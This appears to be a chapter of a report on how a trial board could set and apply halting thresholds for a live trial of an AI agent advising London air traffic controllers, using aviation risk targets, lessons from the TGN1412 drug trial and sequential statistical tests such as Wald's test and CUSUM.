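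The human baseline works better for frequent events. If experts review the agent's recommendations and controllers' own clearances without knowing which are which, the board could require that the agent's share of unsafe ones be no more than, for example, 1.5 times the controllers' share. The board would have to defend the 1.5, but it could measure both shares.

European law uses the same idea for changes to air traffic services. Since January 2020, providers have had to ensure that a changed system is "as safe as before". STAC (2020), the technical service of the French civil aviation authority, interprets this requirement in a note. It reports that when regulators consulted on an earlier version, some in the industry objected that the phrase didn't fit with the need to define safety criteria that would demonstrate an overall safety objective. A service that stays as safe as before can still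 miss an absolute target, and one that becomes slightly less safe can still meet it.

A baseline can also go out of date. Lång and colleagues warn that if trials show AI-assisted screening to be safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much. The comparison in the MASAI trial applies to radiologists who behave as they did in 2021 and 2022.

### An official accident rate

An absolute target does not depend on how well anyone performs today. EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), a safety requirement from the European air navigation organisation, allows air traffic management (ATM) to contribute directly to at most 1.55 accidents involving commercial aircraft per 100 million flight hours, or 2.31 per 100 million flights. ATM contributes directly to an accident if the accident would not have happened without some ATM event. The limit is equivalent to one accident in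 about 65 million flight hours, not far from the illustrative target of one in 100 million used earlier.

ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, publishes the industry's actual accident rates. According to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes* (2026), ICAO counted 85 accidents on 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. Eurocontrol's limit for air traffic management is about 1 percent of that. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. Even with a year of data from the world's flights, it can be unclear whether safety improved, because the result depends on whether one counts crashes or deaths.

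*Quantitative Safety Levels* notes that European states and service providers use the EUROCONTROL figure to define their own targets. They can't just copy it, because it covers all air traffic management (ATM) in a country or region. EUROCONTROL states that the figure doesn't apply directly to individual hazards. Someone first has to divide it among parts of the system, perhaps by phase of flight or type of accident, and the document gives no guidance on adapting it to a particular subsystem.

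Suppose the London board divided the official figure of 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours equally among 100 hazards, one of which is the agent. The agent's share would be 1.55 accidents per 10 billion flight hours. If the board had listed 50 hazards instead, the share would be twice as large for the same agent. The threshold therefore depends on how the board divides the risk as well as on the official figure.

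No short trial could confirm the undivided figure either, because the rule of three would require more than 190 million accident-free flight hours. The target is more useful as a ceiling on the risk the trial may create. Over the London trial's 8,640 flight hours, that ceiling is roughly a 1 in 7,500 chance of an accident to which ATM directly contributes. If the board's other thresholds imply a greater risk, they are too lax.

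### The first dose of a new drug

Medical researchers regularly have to choose a dose of a drug that no human has taken. A board with no precedent can model its approach on their methods and learn just as much from one of their failures.

TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 and expected it to adjust the immune system subtly. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received it, and by midnight all six were in intensive care with a violent immune reaction. *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (Wilkinson, 2006) describes multiple organ failure and amputated fingers and toes.

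Sims's *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose in human* sets out the arithmetic behind the starting dose of the drug TGN1412. It began with 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a dose at which animals had shown no harm, which converts to 16 milligrams per kilogram in humans. US guidance suggested dividing that figure by more than 10 for safety. The starting dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 160 times lower than the converted figure.

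Sims then calculated a dose from the smallest effect the drug might be expected to have on human cells. At 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, the dose the volunteers had received, the antibody would occupy about 90 percent of the receptors it targets. For a drug that stimulates those receptors, Sims suggested that under 10 percent might be more appropriate, which gives a dose of about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, 100 times lower.

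Even a safety factor of 160 can't correct for animals that hardly respond to the drug. *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* (Science|Business) reports the official expert group's view that drugs with a species-specific action carry an "inherent hazard" because they have weaker effects in other animals. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) notes that the Academy of Medical Sciences had already published a similar warning four months before the trial.

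The six men received the drug within an hour, about 12 minutes apart on average, and symptoms began one to two hours after each dose. The last man therefore had his infusion at about the time the first could have started to feel ill. If the organisers had waited two hours after the first dose, they would probably have harmed one man instead of six.

The BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* reports that the UK medicines regulator found that the trial's organisers had nevertheless kept to the agreed protocol and given the correct dose. An immunologist writing on the company's notepaper had called the risk of a clinically apparent reaction of this type "low", without giving a number.

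The expert group led by Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations, including outside expert advice on higher-risk drugs, a broader approach to calculating doses, and giving a new drug to one volunteer at a time, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. The Royal Statistical Society asked organisers to justify the interval between volunteers, estimate in advance how many adverse reactions to expect at each dose, and state how long safety-related laboratory results would take. Later European guidance deals with the whole sequence of doses as well as the first. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017) covers criteria for stopping, continuous review of new data, and rules for moving to the next dose. The contents of the EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* list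 separate precautions to apply between people in the same group and between one group and the next.

For the London agent, the dose would be the exposure in a session, such as the number of aircraft, the hours, and the kinds of recommendation allowed. A board following the original TGN1412 method would find the busiest traffic that the agent handled without trouble in simulation and allow a fraction of it. A board following Sims would look for the least exposure at which the agent could be of any use. That might be an hour in which the agent only suggests when aircraft that have already passed each other can return to their routes, and makes no other recommendations.

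The interval between sessions should also be long enough to evaluate each one before the next begins. If experts need three days to review the first session's recommendations, the board shouldn't allow a second session the next morning.

The analogy is weakest for the effect of a lower dose. Cutting a drug dose to a hundredth usually makes its effect on the body much smaller. Cutting the agent's exposure to a hundredth gives it fewer chances to make an unsafe recommendation, but each one can be just as bad, though light traffic may give the controller more time to correct it. A drug's main danger may also appear within hours, while a fault in the agent might not appear for months, until a particular combination of aircraft triggers it. Small, spaced sessions therefore protect well against frequent errors but poorly against rare ones.

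### Asking experts for numbers

Experts can supply a figure when no records exist, but in an ordinary meeting people tend to settle on whatever the most senior person says. Structured methods try to prevent this by having each expert answer separately and give a range instead of a single number. An expert might estimate that controllers would miss 3 percent of unsafe recommendations, with a 5 percent chance that the true rate is below 1 percent and a 5 percent chance that it is above 12 percent.

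The organisers also ask the experts test questions whose answers only the organisers know. In Roger Cooke's method, an expert's estimates get more weight if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be informative. Suppose two experts each give ten 90 percent ranges, and the true answer falls within nine of the first expert's ranges but only four of the second's. An expert whose ranges each had a 90 percent chance of being right would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts. The board should give the second expert little weight, regardless of experience.

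For London, the test questions could come from radar records and simulator sessions. Controllers might estimate how many aircraft missed their agreed exit levels last August, or how many planted errors a group of colleagues accepted. But no one has worked beside this agent for eight weeks, and a controller who knows last August's traffic well may know nothing about how that would go. Good scores on the test questions are then weaker evidence that the controller can accurately answer the board's question.

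Experts can also say what they would find acceptable. CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* describes SafeOPS, an EU- and industry-funded project that asked air traffic controllers about software that predicts go-arounds, in which a pilot abandons a landing and circles back for another attempt. The researchers held workshops with tower controllers and other specialists to choose situations in which go-arounds are hard to handle, built a prototype to estimate how good the predictions could be, and took the results back to controllers. Initial research showed that the controllers could accept software that missed some go-arounds, as long as its predictions carried 90 percent confidence.

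Requiring 90 percent of the software's go-around predictions to be right is sensible if a missed prediction leaves controllers no worse off than they are today, while a false one makes them rearrange traffic unnecessarily. The standard is also demanding, because go-arounds are very rare. Suppose 3 in 1,000 approaches end in a go-around and the software predicts a third of them. To meet the standard, it could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 9,000 ordinary approaches.

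The London board couldn't reuse the figure, because if 10 percent of the agent's clearance recommendations were unsafe, the trial would produce 2,160 unsafe ones. The board could divide the question as SafeOPS did and ask controllers separately about missed conflicts and bad advice. Their answers would still be opinions given in a workshop, and controllers who say they can tolerate missed conflicts may later stop looking for conflicts themselves. A missed prediction would then leave them worse off than they are today.

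### When live results leave the predicted range

Before the trial, the developers can run the planned sessions many times in the digital twin and record how much each metric varies. If 95 percent of the simulated weeks contain between 4 and 16 conflict alerts, the board could pause the trial after any live week outside that range.

A week of results outside the range the simulation predicted would show that live operation differs from the simulation, which the board relied on when it approved the agent for live use. This wouldn't show that the agent was dangerous, but it can justify a pause even if the results look good, because a week without a single alert may mean excellent control or a broken data feed.

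The more metrics the board watches, the wider each metric's range has to be. If the board watched 14 independent metrics, each with a 95 percent range, at least one would fall outside its range in about half of all ordinary weeks. With 99.5 percent ranges, this would happen in about 7 percent of them.

When a simulation's predicted range serves as the threshold, greater uncertainty in the simulation makes the threshold laxer. If the developers know little about how alerts arise, the simulation might predict anything from 0 to 60 a week, and the trial would hardly ever leave that range. The board can avoid this by setting a maximum width for the range beforehand and using another source to set the threshold for any metric whose range is wider.

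Testing the twin's predictions for individual aircraft is a more direct check. Keane and colleagues suggest measuring how often the twin's range of possible paths includes the path the aircraft flew. They would break down accuracy by manoeuvre and aircraft type, since a good overall average can hide one type that the twin predicts badly. When testing the twin's single best prediction of a path, they would restart the comparison at every radar update (6 seconds) or every new clearance, because errors grow over time.

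A live trial could use the same test. The twin's 95 percent ranges should contain the real positions of about 380 out of 400 aircraft. If they contained only 320, chance would be very unlikely to explain the shortfall. The board would also have reason to doubt any automatic safety checks on the agent's recommendations that relied on the same predictions.

None of this helps much with overrides or workload, because the twin simulates aircraft but not controllers reading advice. The predicted ranges for those metrics would have to come from sessions with real controllers in the simulator. There will be far fewer of these sessions, and the controllers will know that the traffic isn't real.

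### Working backwards from tolerable harm

A harm budget starts with the risk that the board is prepared to run over the whole trial and calculates how often the agent may be wrong. Four numbers determine the expected harm:

expected serious losses of separation = recommendations × share that are unsafe × share of those that the controller misses × share of missed ones that become serious losses

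Take the 21,600 recommendations of the London example. Suppose that the controller misses 2 percent of unsafe recommendations, that 1 percent of the missed ones lead to a serious loss of separation, and that the board tolerates a 1 percent risk of one such loss during the trial. For risks this small, the expected number of losses is almost the same as the probability of at least one. The largest tolerable share of unsafe recommendations is therefore

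0.01 / (21,600 × 0.02 × 0.01) = 0.0023, or about 0.23 percent

That allows 50 unsafe recommendations in the whole trial. If the controller misses 10 percent of them instead of 2 percent, the limit falls to about 0.05 percent, or 10 recommendations.

| Unsafe recommendations that the controller misses | Missed ones that become serious losses | Highest tolerable share of unsafe recommendations | Number in the trial |
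|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.23% | 50 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.05% | 10 |
| 2% | 5% | 0.05% | 10 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.01% | 2 |

These figures are invented, but the method has an advantage over the other sources. It breaks a question nobody can answer directly, such as how many unsafe recommendations are too many, into several smaller ones, and it shows which answer matters most. An agent whose recommendations were unsafe 1 percent of the time would exceed the budget more than fourfold, even with the attentive controller.

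The share of unsafe recommendations that controllers miss is probably the hardest number to defend. No one seems to have published a measurement of it for an agent like this one, and it may rise during the trial if controllers gradually become passive observers. The board could estimate it by planting errors in the simulator. But if controllers missed 2 out of 100 planted errors, the 95 percent interval for their true miss rate would be about 0.2 to 7 percent. A board that treated the 2 percent as exact would allow the agent 50 unsafe recommendations, when a true rate of 7 percent would permit only 14.

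To estimate the share of missed errors that become serious, the board must first define "serious". EUROCONTROL's example of a serious incident is a separation of less than half the minimum, without the crew or controllers fully in control of the situation. The developers could then take recommendations that experts had judged unsafe, simulate each one many times in the twin with nobody intervening, and count how often the aircraft came that close. This would probably overstate the share, because in reality a pilot, or the controller who missed the original mistake, might notice the conflict later.

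Multiplying averages can also hide a connection between them. Controllers mostly catch the obvious mistakes, so the ones they miss may be mainly those that become visible late, when there is little time to correct them. The share that becomes serious should therefore be a share of missed mistakes, not of all unsafe recommendations. The formula also leaves out conflicts for which the agent makes no recommendation, so if the board wants a single budget for the trial, it has to reserve part of it for those.

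After setting a limit, the board has to find out whether the agent meets it. By the rule of three, reviewers would need to check about 1,300 independent recommendations and find none unsafe to be 95 percent confident that the unsafe rate is below 0.23 percent. For the stricter limit, they would need about 6,500. At 120 recommendations a day, collecting enough would take about 11 days for the first limit and 54 for the stricter one. A shadow trial can supply either number without exposing anyone to unsafe recommendations, so the board could make this check an entry criterion and have most of the evidence before the live trial starts.

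The board can also check the budget against the official accident rate. Eurocontrol's figure allowed about a 1 in 7,500 chance of an accident over the trial. A 1 percent risk of a serious loss of separation stays within that only if fewer than about 1 in 75 such losses end in an accident. Even then, this one trial would use up the whole allowance for ATM in its airspace. If the board gave the agent only a tenth of the allowance, fewer than about 1 in 750 losses could end in an accident. The board may well be able to show this from incident records, but until it does, the 1 percent is arbitrary.

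### Who may decide what is tolerable

The shares in the harm budget are matters of fact, and better evidence can improve the estimates. But no experiment could show that the tolerated risk should be 1 percent rather than 2 percent.

EUROCONTROL requires providers to keep risks within levels that at least meet those approved by a designated authority, the body a state makes responsible for regulating aviation safety. In the UK, this is the Civil Aviation Authority. There is good reason not to let the people running the trial set the threshold, since they have a stake in the result. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* lists evidence for wider deployment among the things NATS wants from the trial. The regulator also has an interest, because it wants data for a future regulatory framework, but it doesn't gain from the agent's success in the same way.

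The people who bear the risk also have a claim to a say in its limit. The Royal Statistical Society called for public debate about the maximum acceptable risk for healthy volunteers in first trials, and wanted volunteers to see every aspect of a trial's design except who would receive the drug. In MASAI, an ethics authority waived written consent, but the women received information about the study and could opt out, as 127 of 80,160 did. Passengers crossing the London sector would not be able to opt out, and according to the case study, even their pilots may not know about the agent. People who can't refuse a risk have a stronger claim to have its limit set by somebody accountable to them.

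In a public debate, people might decide that no added risk is acceptable. Taken literally, that would rule out the trial and almost any other change to air traffic control, including changes that would make flying safer in the long run. Regulators may also know less than the board about a particular sector. It seems reasonable for the board to propose a tolerated risk, alongside the risk in the same sector without the agent, and for the regulator to approve or lower it before the trial begins. Both should publish the number, because nobody can compare a word like "low", which the immunologist used for TGN1412, with another risk.

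The Royal Statistical Society also recommended that a trial's sponsor and the regulator classify the risk of the proposed doses independently. Similarly, NATS and the Civil Aviation Authority could each write down a range for the controller's miss rate before seeing the other's. If one wrote 1 to 3 percent and the other 5 to 20 percent, they would find their main disagreement before the trial involved any aircraft.

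### Provisional thresholds

Eurocontrol set a limit for accidents in 2001 but left the limits for less severe incidents blank, to be set once it had enough consistent data. A regulator can reasonably leave a limit blank when it lacks the evidence to set one. A trial board can't do that with its halting threshold, but it can adopt a figure and say that it expects to revise it.

A threshold set without a comparable trial should start strict. Early in the trial, the board knows least about the agent and the controllers, and a needless pause disrupts little because few people have reorganised their work around the system. The London board could begin by assuming that controllers miss 10 percent of unsafe recommendations, which gives the limit of 0.05 percent. The first 30 days include 3,600 recommendations, so this limit allows fewer than two unsafe ones, and the board would pause the trial at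 the second.

An agent whose true rate was 0.02 percent, less than half the limit, would still have about a 16 percent chance of being paused in those 30 days. The board should tell the developers and controllers this beforehand. Otherwise they may treat the first pause as proof that the threshold is absurd and press the board to drop it.

Evidence for relaxing the threshold has to be about the assumption that made it strict. A first month without incidents is weak evidence of how many unsafe recommendations controllers would miss, since there may have been none to miss. Planting errors in the simulator gives much better evidence. If controllers missed 6 of 300, the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the miss rate would be about 4.3 percent, and the limit could rise from 0.05 to about 0.11 percent. It shouldn't rise to 0.23 percent, the limit based on a 2 percent miss rate, even though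 2 percent is the rate observed in the simulator.

This evidence takes a long time to collect. If testers keep planted errors rare, at 1 in every 50 recommendations, and the agent makes 30 recommendations an hour, 300 planted errors will take 500 hours of simulator time, or 50 hours for each of ten controllers. The board may decide that a looser threshold isn't worth the effort and keep the strict one.

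The board may be tempted to loosen a provisional threshold whenever the trial reaches it. Changing a threshold after seeing the results it applies to defeats its purpose. The board should therefore schedule reviews in advance, for example after every 5,000 recommendations, and write the harm-budget formula and the rule for updating the miss rate into the criteria. Any new limit would then be based on the planted-error sessions, not on how well the trial seemed to be going. The board could tighten the limit at any time, but loosen it only at a review.

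## Halting rules when the data are checked repeatedly

The London board will see a new count of unsafe recommendations every day for 180 days, and it could halt the trial on any of those days. A limit that works well for a single check can produce far too many halts when the board applies it daily.

### One serious event or too many lesser ones

A halting criterion can pause the trial after one serious event (a single-event trigger) or when lesser events happen more often than the board will accept (a rate trigger).

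Single-event triggers suit incidents so severe or unexpected that the board would want an investigation after the first one. In London these might include a loss of separation after a controller followed the agent's advice, a recommendation displayed outside the operating envelope, or the discovery that the software in use is not the version that passed the entry tests. The last two may harm nobody, but either would mean the trial is no longer running as the board approved it.

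Rules that pause the trial after every event don't suit common events. If 0.2 percent of the agent's 21,600 recommendations are unsafe, the trial will contain about 43 of them. A three-day review after each would pause the trial for about 129 days. Unsafe recommendations, overrides, conflict alerts and missed exit levels therefore need triggers based on their rate.

Even a single serious event can be a false alarm. Suppose the sector would average one loss of separation per 20,000 flight hours without the agent (an invented figure). Even if the agent made no difference, the trial's 8,640 flight hours would have about a 35 percent chance of including at least one such loss. The board could limit the trigger to losses in which the agent's advice played a part, but it may have to pause the trial to find out whether it did.

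A computer can apply some of these triggers. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file of rules that accompanies an AI agent and sets automatic-fail thresholds for some performance and safety metrics. Crossing a threshold starts an audit or an escalation, and the validation software rejects any file without a threshold. This approach would work well for triggers based on the age of the input data or the software version. The board has to write down a number, but the file doesn't help it choose one.

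### Four stop conditions in a Boston clinic

One trial of an AI system with real patients used single-event triggers. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, patients of a Boston primary care practice chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the study's staff sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see them. The trial had no comparison group.

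A physician watched each chat live on a shared screen and had to interrupt it if there was immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, significant emotional distress related to the chat, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end the session. After the chat, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

The researchers also planned one pause that did not depend on the results. After the first ten patients, they stopped recruiting until hospital staff had reviewed all the data, including the transcripts. They then resumed without changing the protocol. A scheduled pause like this can't be a false alarm, and it gives the board a chance to notice problems it has no metric for.

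The supervising physicians stopped none of the 100 completed chats. A stopped chat would not have counted as completed, so any stops would be among the 14 other patients who started. Brodeur and colleagues attribute seven of these cases to protocol deviations or patients' technical problems, five to system failures, and two to the later discovery that the patient met an exclusion criterion.

Zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3 percent, by the rule of three. The researchers switched to a faster model after 50 chats, so the bound for either version alone is about 6 percent. The study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and emergencies, and the patients knew that a physician was watching.

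The count of zero stops depends on how the supervisors interpreted "potential for clinical harm". In three chats they spoke to the patient without recording a stop. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026) announced the study's later publication in *The Lancet* for Google. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. A stricter supervisor might have stopped one or two of them. A rate trigger for such remarks would have recorded these lesser events as evidence about AMIE, whether or not a supervisor saw potential for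 clinical harm in them.

AMIE's four conditions ended a conversation, not the study. The equivalent in London is a controller rejecting one recommendation, so the board needs further rules for pausing the whole trial. Nobody can apply those rules until somebody notices the event. Brodeur and colleagues mention another medical chatbot, Alan Health's Mo, whose every reply a physician must rate within 15 minutes, but two aircraft on converging paths could pass each other well before then.

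### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

With a rate trigger, the board has to decide whether a high count is due to chance or to the agent being worse than it should be. A conventional significance test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time only if the board applies it once. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) shows that, in a trial of two equally good treatments, repeating the test as data accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm above 5 percent.

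| Looks at the 5 percent level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five tests on separate sets of data would give a false alarm 23 percent of the time. Five looks at one trial give a false alarm less often because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. The rate is still nearly three times the 5 percent that the researchers thought they had accepted. It approaches 100 percent as the number of looks grows, and if Pocock's figures carry over, it would be around 40 percent for a London board that tested the data on each of 180 days.

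Pocock describes a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 of which had analysed their results while still under way. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Large clinical trials now routinely plan these interim analyses, according to *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes*.

### Boundaries for a fixed number of looks

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at about 5 percent. The board first decides how many looks it will take, then chooses how strict to be at each. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares the three best-known schemes. The table lists the threshold that the p-value must fall below at each of five evenly spaced looks.

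| Look | Pocock | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

Pocock's boundary is equally strict at every look. Haybittle-Peto is very strict until the final look, then uses the ordinary 5 percent significance level, which lets the overall error rate rise slightly above 5 percent. O'Brien-Fleming starts with a standard that is almost impossible to meet and relaxes it as data accumulate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* defines Pocock's boundary as a constant critical value for the standardised difference, and O'Brien-Fleming's as a constant divided by the square root of the information collected so far.

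The choice of boundary can decide whether a result counts as significant, so researchers who could choose it after seeing the data could choose their conclusion. In Pocock's example, a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, 23 of 67 patients had responded to one and 31 of 59 to the other by the fifth look, giving a p-value of about 0.039. That is not significant by Pocock's boundary, and he called the difference interesting but inconclusive. It would have been narrowly significant by the other two boundaries.

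For a London board worried about harm, the boundaries differ most at the start. Suppose the board schedules five reviews, one after every 4,320 recommendations, and considers 0.2 percent unsafe acceptable. It would expect about 9 unsafe recommendations by the first review, and to halt there it would need 17 under Pocock's boundary, 21 under Haybittle-Peto and 26 under O'Brien-Fleming. (The p-values are for two-sided tests, so only half of each covers rates that are too high.) O'Brien-Fleming is popular because it prevents a declaration of success based on little early data, but this also makes it slow to detect harm in the first weeks.

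### Spending the error at irregular looks

Those boundaries depend on the board knowing how many reviews it will hold and spacing them evenly. But reviews can be delayed when experts fall ill or traffic is lighter than expected. Gordon Lan and David DeMets dealt with this by spreading the 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the course of the trial. Before the trial, the board chooses a function that gives the total chance of a false alarm allowed by the time any given fraction of the planned data is in. At each review, the board calculates that fraction and sets the boundary so that the total chance of a false alarm up to then matches the function.

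Under an O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function, for example, the board can use up to 0.56 of its 5 percentage points of false-positive risk by the halfway point of the trial. If the review slips until 53 percent of the data are in, the limit rises to 0.71. The board can add or move a review, provided the interim results don't prompt the change.

Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial that used this method to test a procedure for removing blood clots after a stroke. The researchers planned to enrol 690 patients and look at the results after 25, 50 and 75 percent of them had completed 90 days of follow-up. At the first look the p-value was 0.004, well below the boundary of 0.0125, and they stopped enrolment because the procedure worked. By then they had 90-day results for 174 patients but had enrolled 221.

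London would have the same lag. If experts take three days to judge each recommendation, another 360 recommendations will have reached the controller before the board learns that the count has crossed the boundary. The board should judge the most suspicious recommendations first, or accept that any halt will come a few days late.

### Wald's test for unsafe recommendations

If the board held five evenly spaced reviews over 180 days, the first would come on day 36. If 5 percent of recommendations were unsafe, controllers would have received 216 unsafe ones by then. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald described in 1945, lets the board update its evidence after every recommendation.

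The board names two rates. Here 0.2 percent unsafe is acceptable, slightly below the 0.23 percent limit from the harm budget, and 0.6 percent is unacceptable. It also names two error rates, a 5 percent chance of halting an acceptable agent and a 10 percent chance of passing an unacceptable one. The score starts at zero. Each recommendation changes it by the logarithm of a ratio, which compares how likely that result is at the unacceptable rate with how likely it is at the acceptable one:

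unsafe recommendation: ln(0.006 / 0.002) = +1.0986

safe recommendation: ln(0.994 / 0.998) = −0.0040

The board halts the trial when the score reaches ln(0.90 / 0.05) = ln 18 = 2.890. At that point the results are 18 times as likely from an unacceptable agent as from an acceptable one.

| Recommendations so far | Unsafe ones expected at 0.2% | Unsafe ones that halt the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | 0.2 | 3 |
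| 1,000 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 21 |
| 21,600 | 43 | 82 |

Two unsafe recommendations can never cause a halt, because they add only 2.197 to the score. Three are enough if they come within the first 103 recommendations. If the third comes at the 104th, the safe recommendations before it will have lowered the score enough to keep it just below the limit. If 5 percent of an agent's recommendations were unsafe, it would have about an 89 percent chance of causing a halt within the first 103, which is less than one day of the trial. A board that prefers to start with the stricter limit of 0.05 percent can use the same arithmetic with lower rates.

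Wald's full test also has a lower boundary, ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.251, at which testing ends and the agent passes. An agent would reach it after 561 safe recommendations in a row. With both boundaries, the test needs about 1,100 recommendations on average, whether the true rate is 0.2 or 0.6 percent. A test with the same error rates that checks the data only once, at the end, needs about 1,970.

The London board has no reason to stop checking after 561 recommendations, so it can ignore the lower boundary and keep counting, as the table assumes. The chance of halting an acceptable agent is then at most 1 in 18 (5.6 percent), however long the trial runs.

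Manufacturers used Wald's test for quality control during the Second World War, but it never became common in clinical trials. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this may be because the test can go on forever if the truth lies between the two hypotheses. The test does end eventually, but nobody can predict when, which makes it hard to plan recruitment and staffing. This matters less for the London trial, which ends after 180 days regardless.

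The gap between the two rates is a bigger problem. An agent that makes unsafe recommendations 0.3 percent of the time exceeds the rate the board wanted by half, yet it would trigger a halt only about 30 percent of the time. If the board would regret missing such an agent, it should lower the unacceptable rate, though the test will need more data to tell the two rates apart.

### Confidence sequences

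Wald's test gives the board a decision but no estimate of the agent's unsafe rate. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval gives an estimate, but the 95 percent applies to one interval calculated at a time fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment of the trial, with a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that this guarantee holds even if the data are checked continuously and the trial is stopped at any time. A board could therefore halt because the count looked alarming or because funding ran out, and still trust the interval.

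The construction works as if each possible unsafe rate had a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against it at odds that would be fair if that rate were true. If the rate is true, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. When a gambler reaches £20, the statistician rules out that gambler's rate, and the remaining rates form the interval. Wald's test uses one such gambler, who bets against 0.2 percent and in favour of 0.6 percent, with the limit at £18.

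A confidence sequence allows the data to be checked at any time, but its intervals are wider than ordinary ones. After 21 unsafe recommendations in 5,000, an ordinary interval for the unsafe rate runs from 0.26 to 0.64 percent. A confidence sequence that the board had tuned beforehand for rates around 0.5 percent would run from 0.20 to 0.76 percent. The trial would halt at this count under Wald's test, but it would take one more unsafe recommendation for the confidence sequence to rule out a rate of 0.2 percent.

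Some types of confidence sequence would serve London badly. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) simulates 100,000 coin flips and includes one type that is valid throughout but never narrows to a single value, however much data arrive. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes sequences whose guarantee holds for any amount of data from those that rely on a large-sample approximation. With only three or seven unsafe recommendations to go on, the board should insist on a guarantee that holds for any amount of data.

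### When events cluster or the rate drifts

Wald's test assumes that recommendations are independent. Suppose an acceptable agent's unsafe recommendations always come in groups of three about the same aircraft. The overall rate is still 0.2 percent, but a single difficult aircraft can halt the trial. The chance of a halt within the first 103 recommendations is about 6.5 percent, already more than the 5 percent the board allowed for the whole test. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) points out that correlation between observations worsens the problem that repeated looks cause.

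The board can reduce this problem by counting all unsafe recommendations about the same conflict as one episode and applying the acceptable and unacceptable rates to episodes. It has to define an episode before the trial, because otherwise people who want to avoid a halt will find reasons to merge two episodes into one. It should also keep counting individual unsafe recommendations, because each of the three gave the controller a separate chance to make a mistake.

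Drift is harder to deal with. The London policy is frozen, but the traffic changes with the seasons. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 recommendations at the acceptable rate, which takes about 83 days, and then new summer routes raise its unsafe rate to 0.6 percent. Because the score would have fallen to about −18 by then, it would take about 8,000 more recommendations, or more than two months, to reach 2.890 and trigger a halt.

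The usual remedy is a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which follows the same rule except that the score never falls below zero. The board would then detect the change after about 900 recommendations on average, or just over a week. But an acceptable agent would cause false alarms more often, about once every 12,000 recommendations, so the board should expect one or two needless pauses in 180 days. Raising the limit would make these pauses rarer but detection slower.

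*Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) extends confidence sequences to counts of events whose rate varies over time. This fits conflict alerts in a sector with busy and quiet hours.

Not every change warrants a halt, because some, such as new summer routes, may alter the traffic without making the agent's advice worse. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes methods that look specifically for changes that damage performance, which avoids costly interventions over harmless ones. It adds that nobody has yet applied these methods to judging whether the evidence used in AI governance is sufficient. For London, the CUSUM is easier than these methods to explain to controllers and a regulator, and its false alarms are easier to predict.

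### Why halting needs less evidence than declaring success

Suppose the board began the trial believing there was only a 2 percent chance that the agent was unacceptable. When Wald's test reaches its limit, the evidence multiplies the odds by 18, which raises that probability to about 27 percent. The agent is still more likely to be acceptable than not, but a 27 percent chance that controllers are receiving dangerous advice easily justifies halting the trial to investigate. Deploying the agent in every sector would require much more than a 27 percent chance that it was safe.

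A needless halt is also easier to undo than a mistaken verdict of success, because the agent can return the following week, whereas the board might discover a mistaken verdict only after a serious event. The board can therefore halt the trial on doubt alone, but success must be demonstrated before the board declares it.

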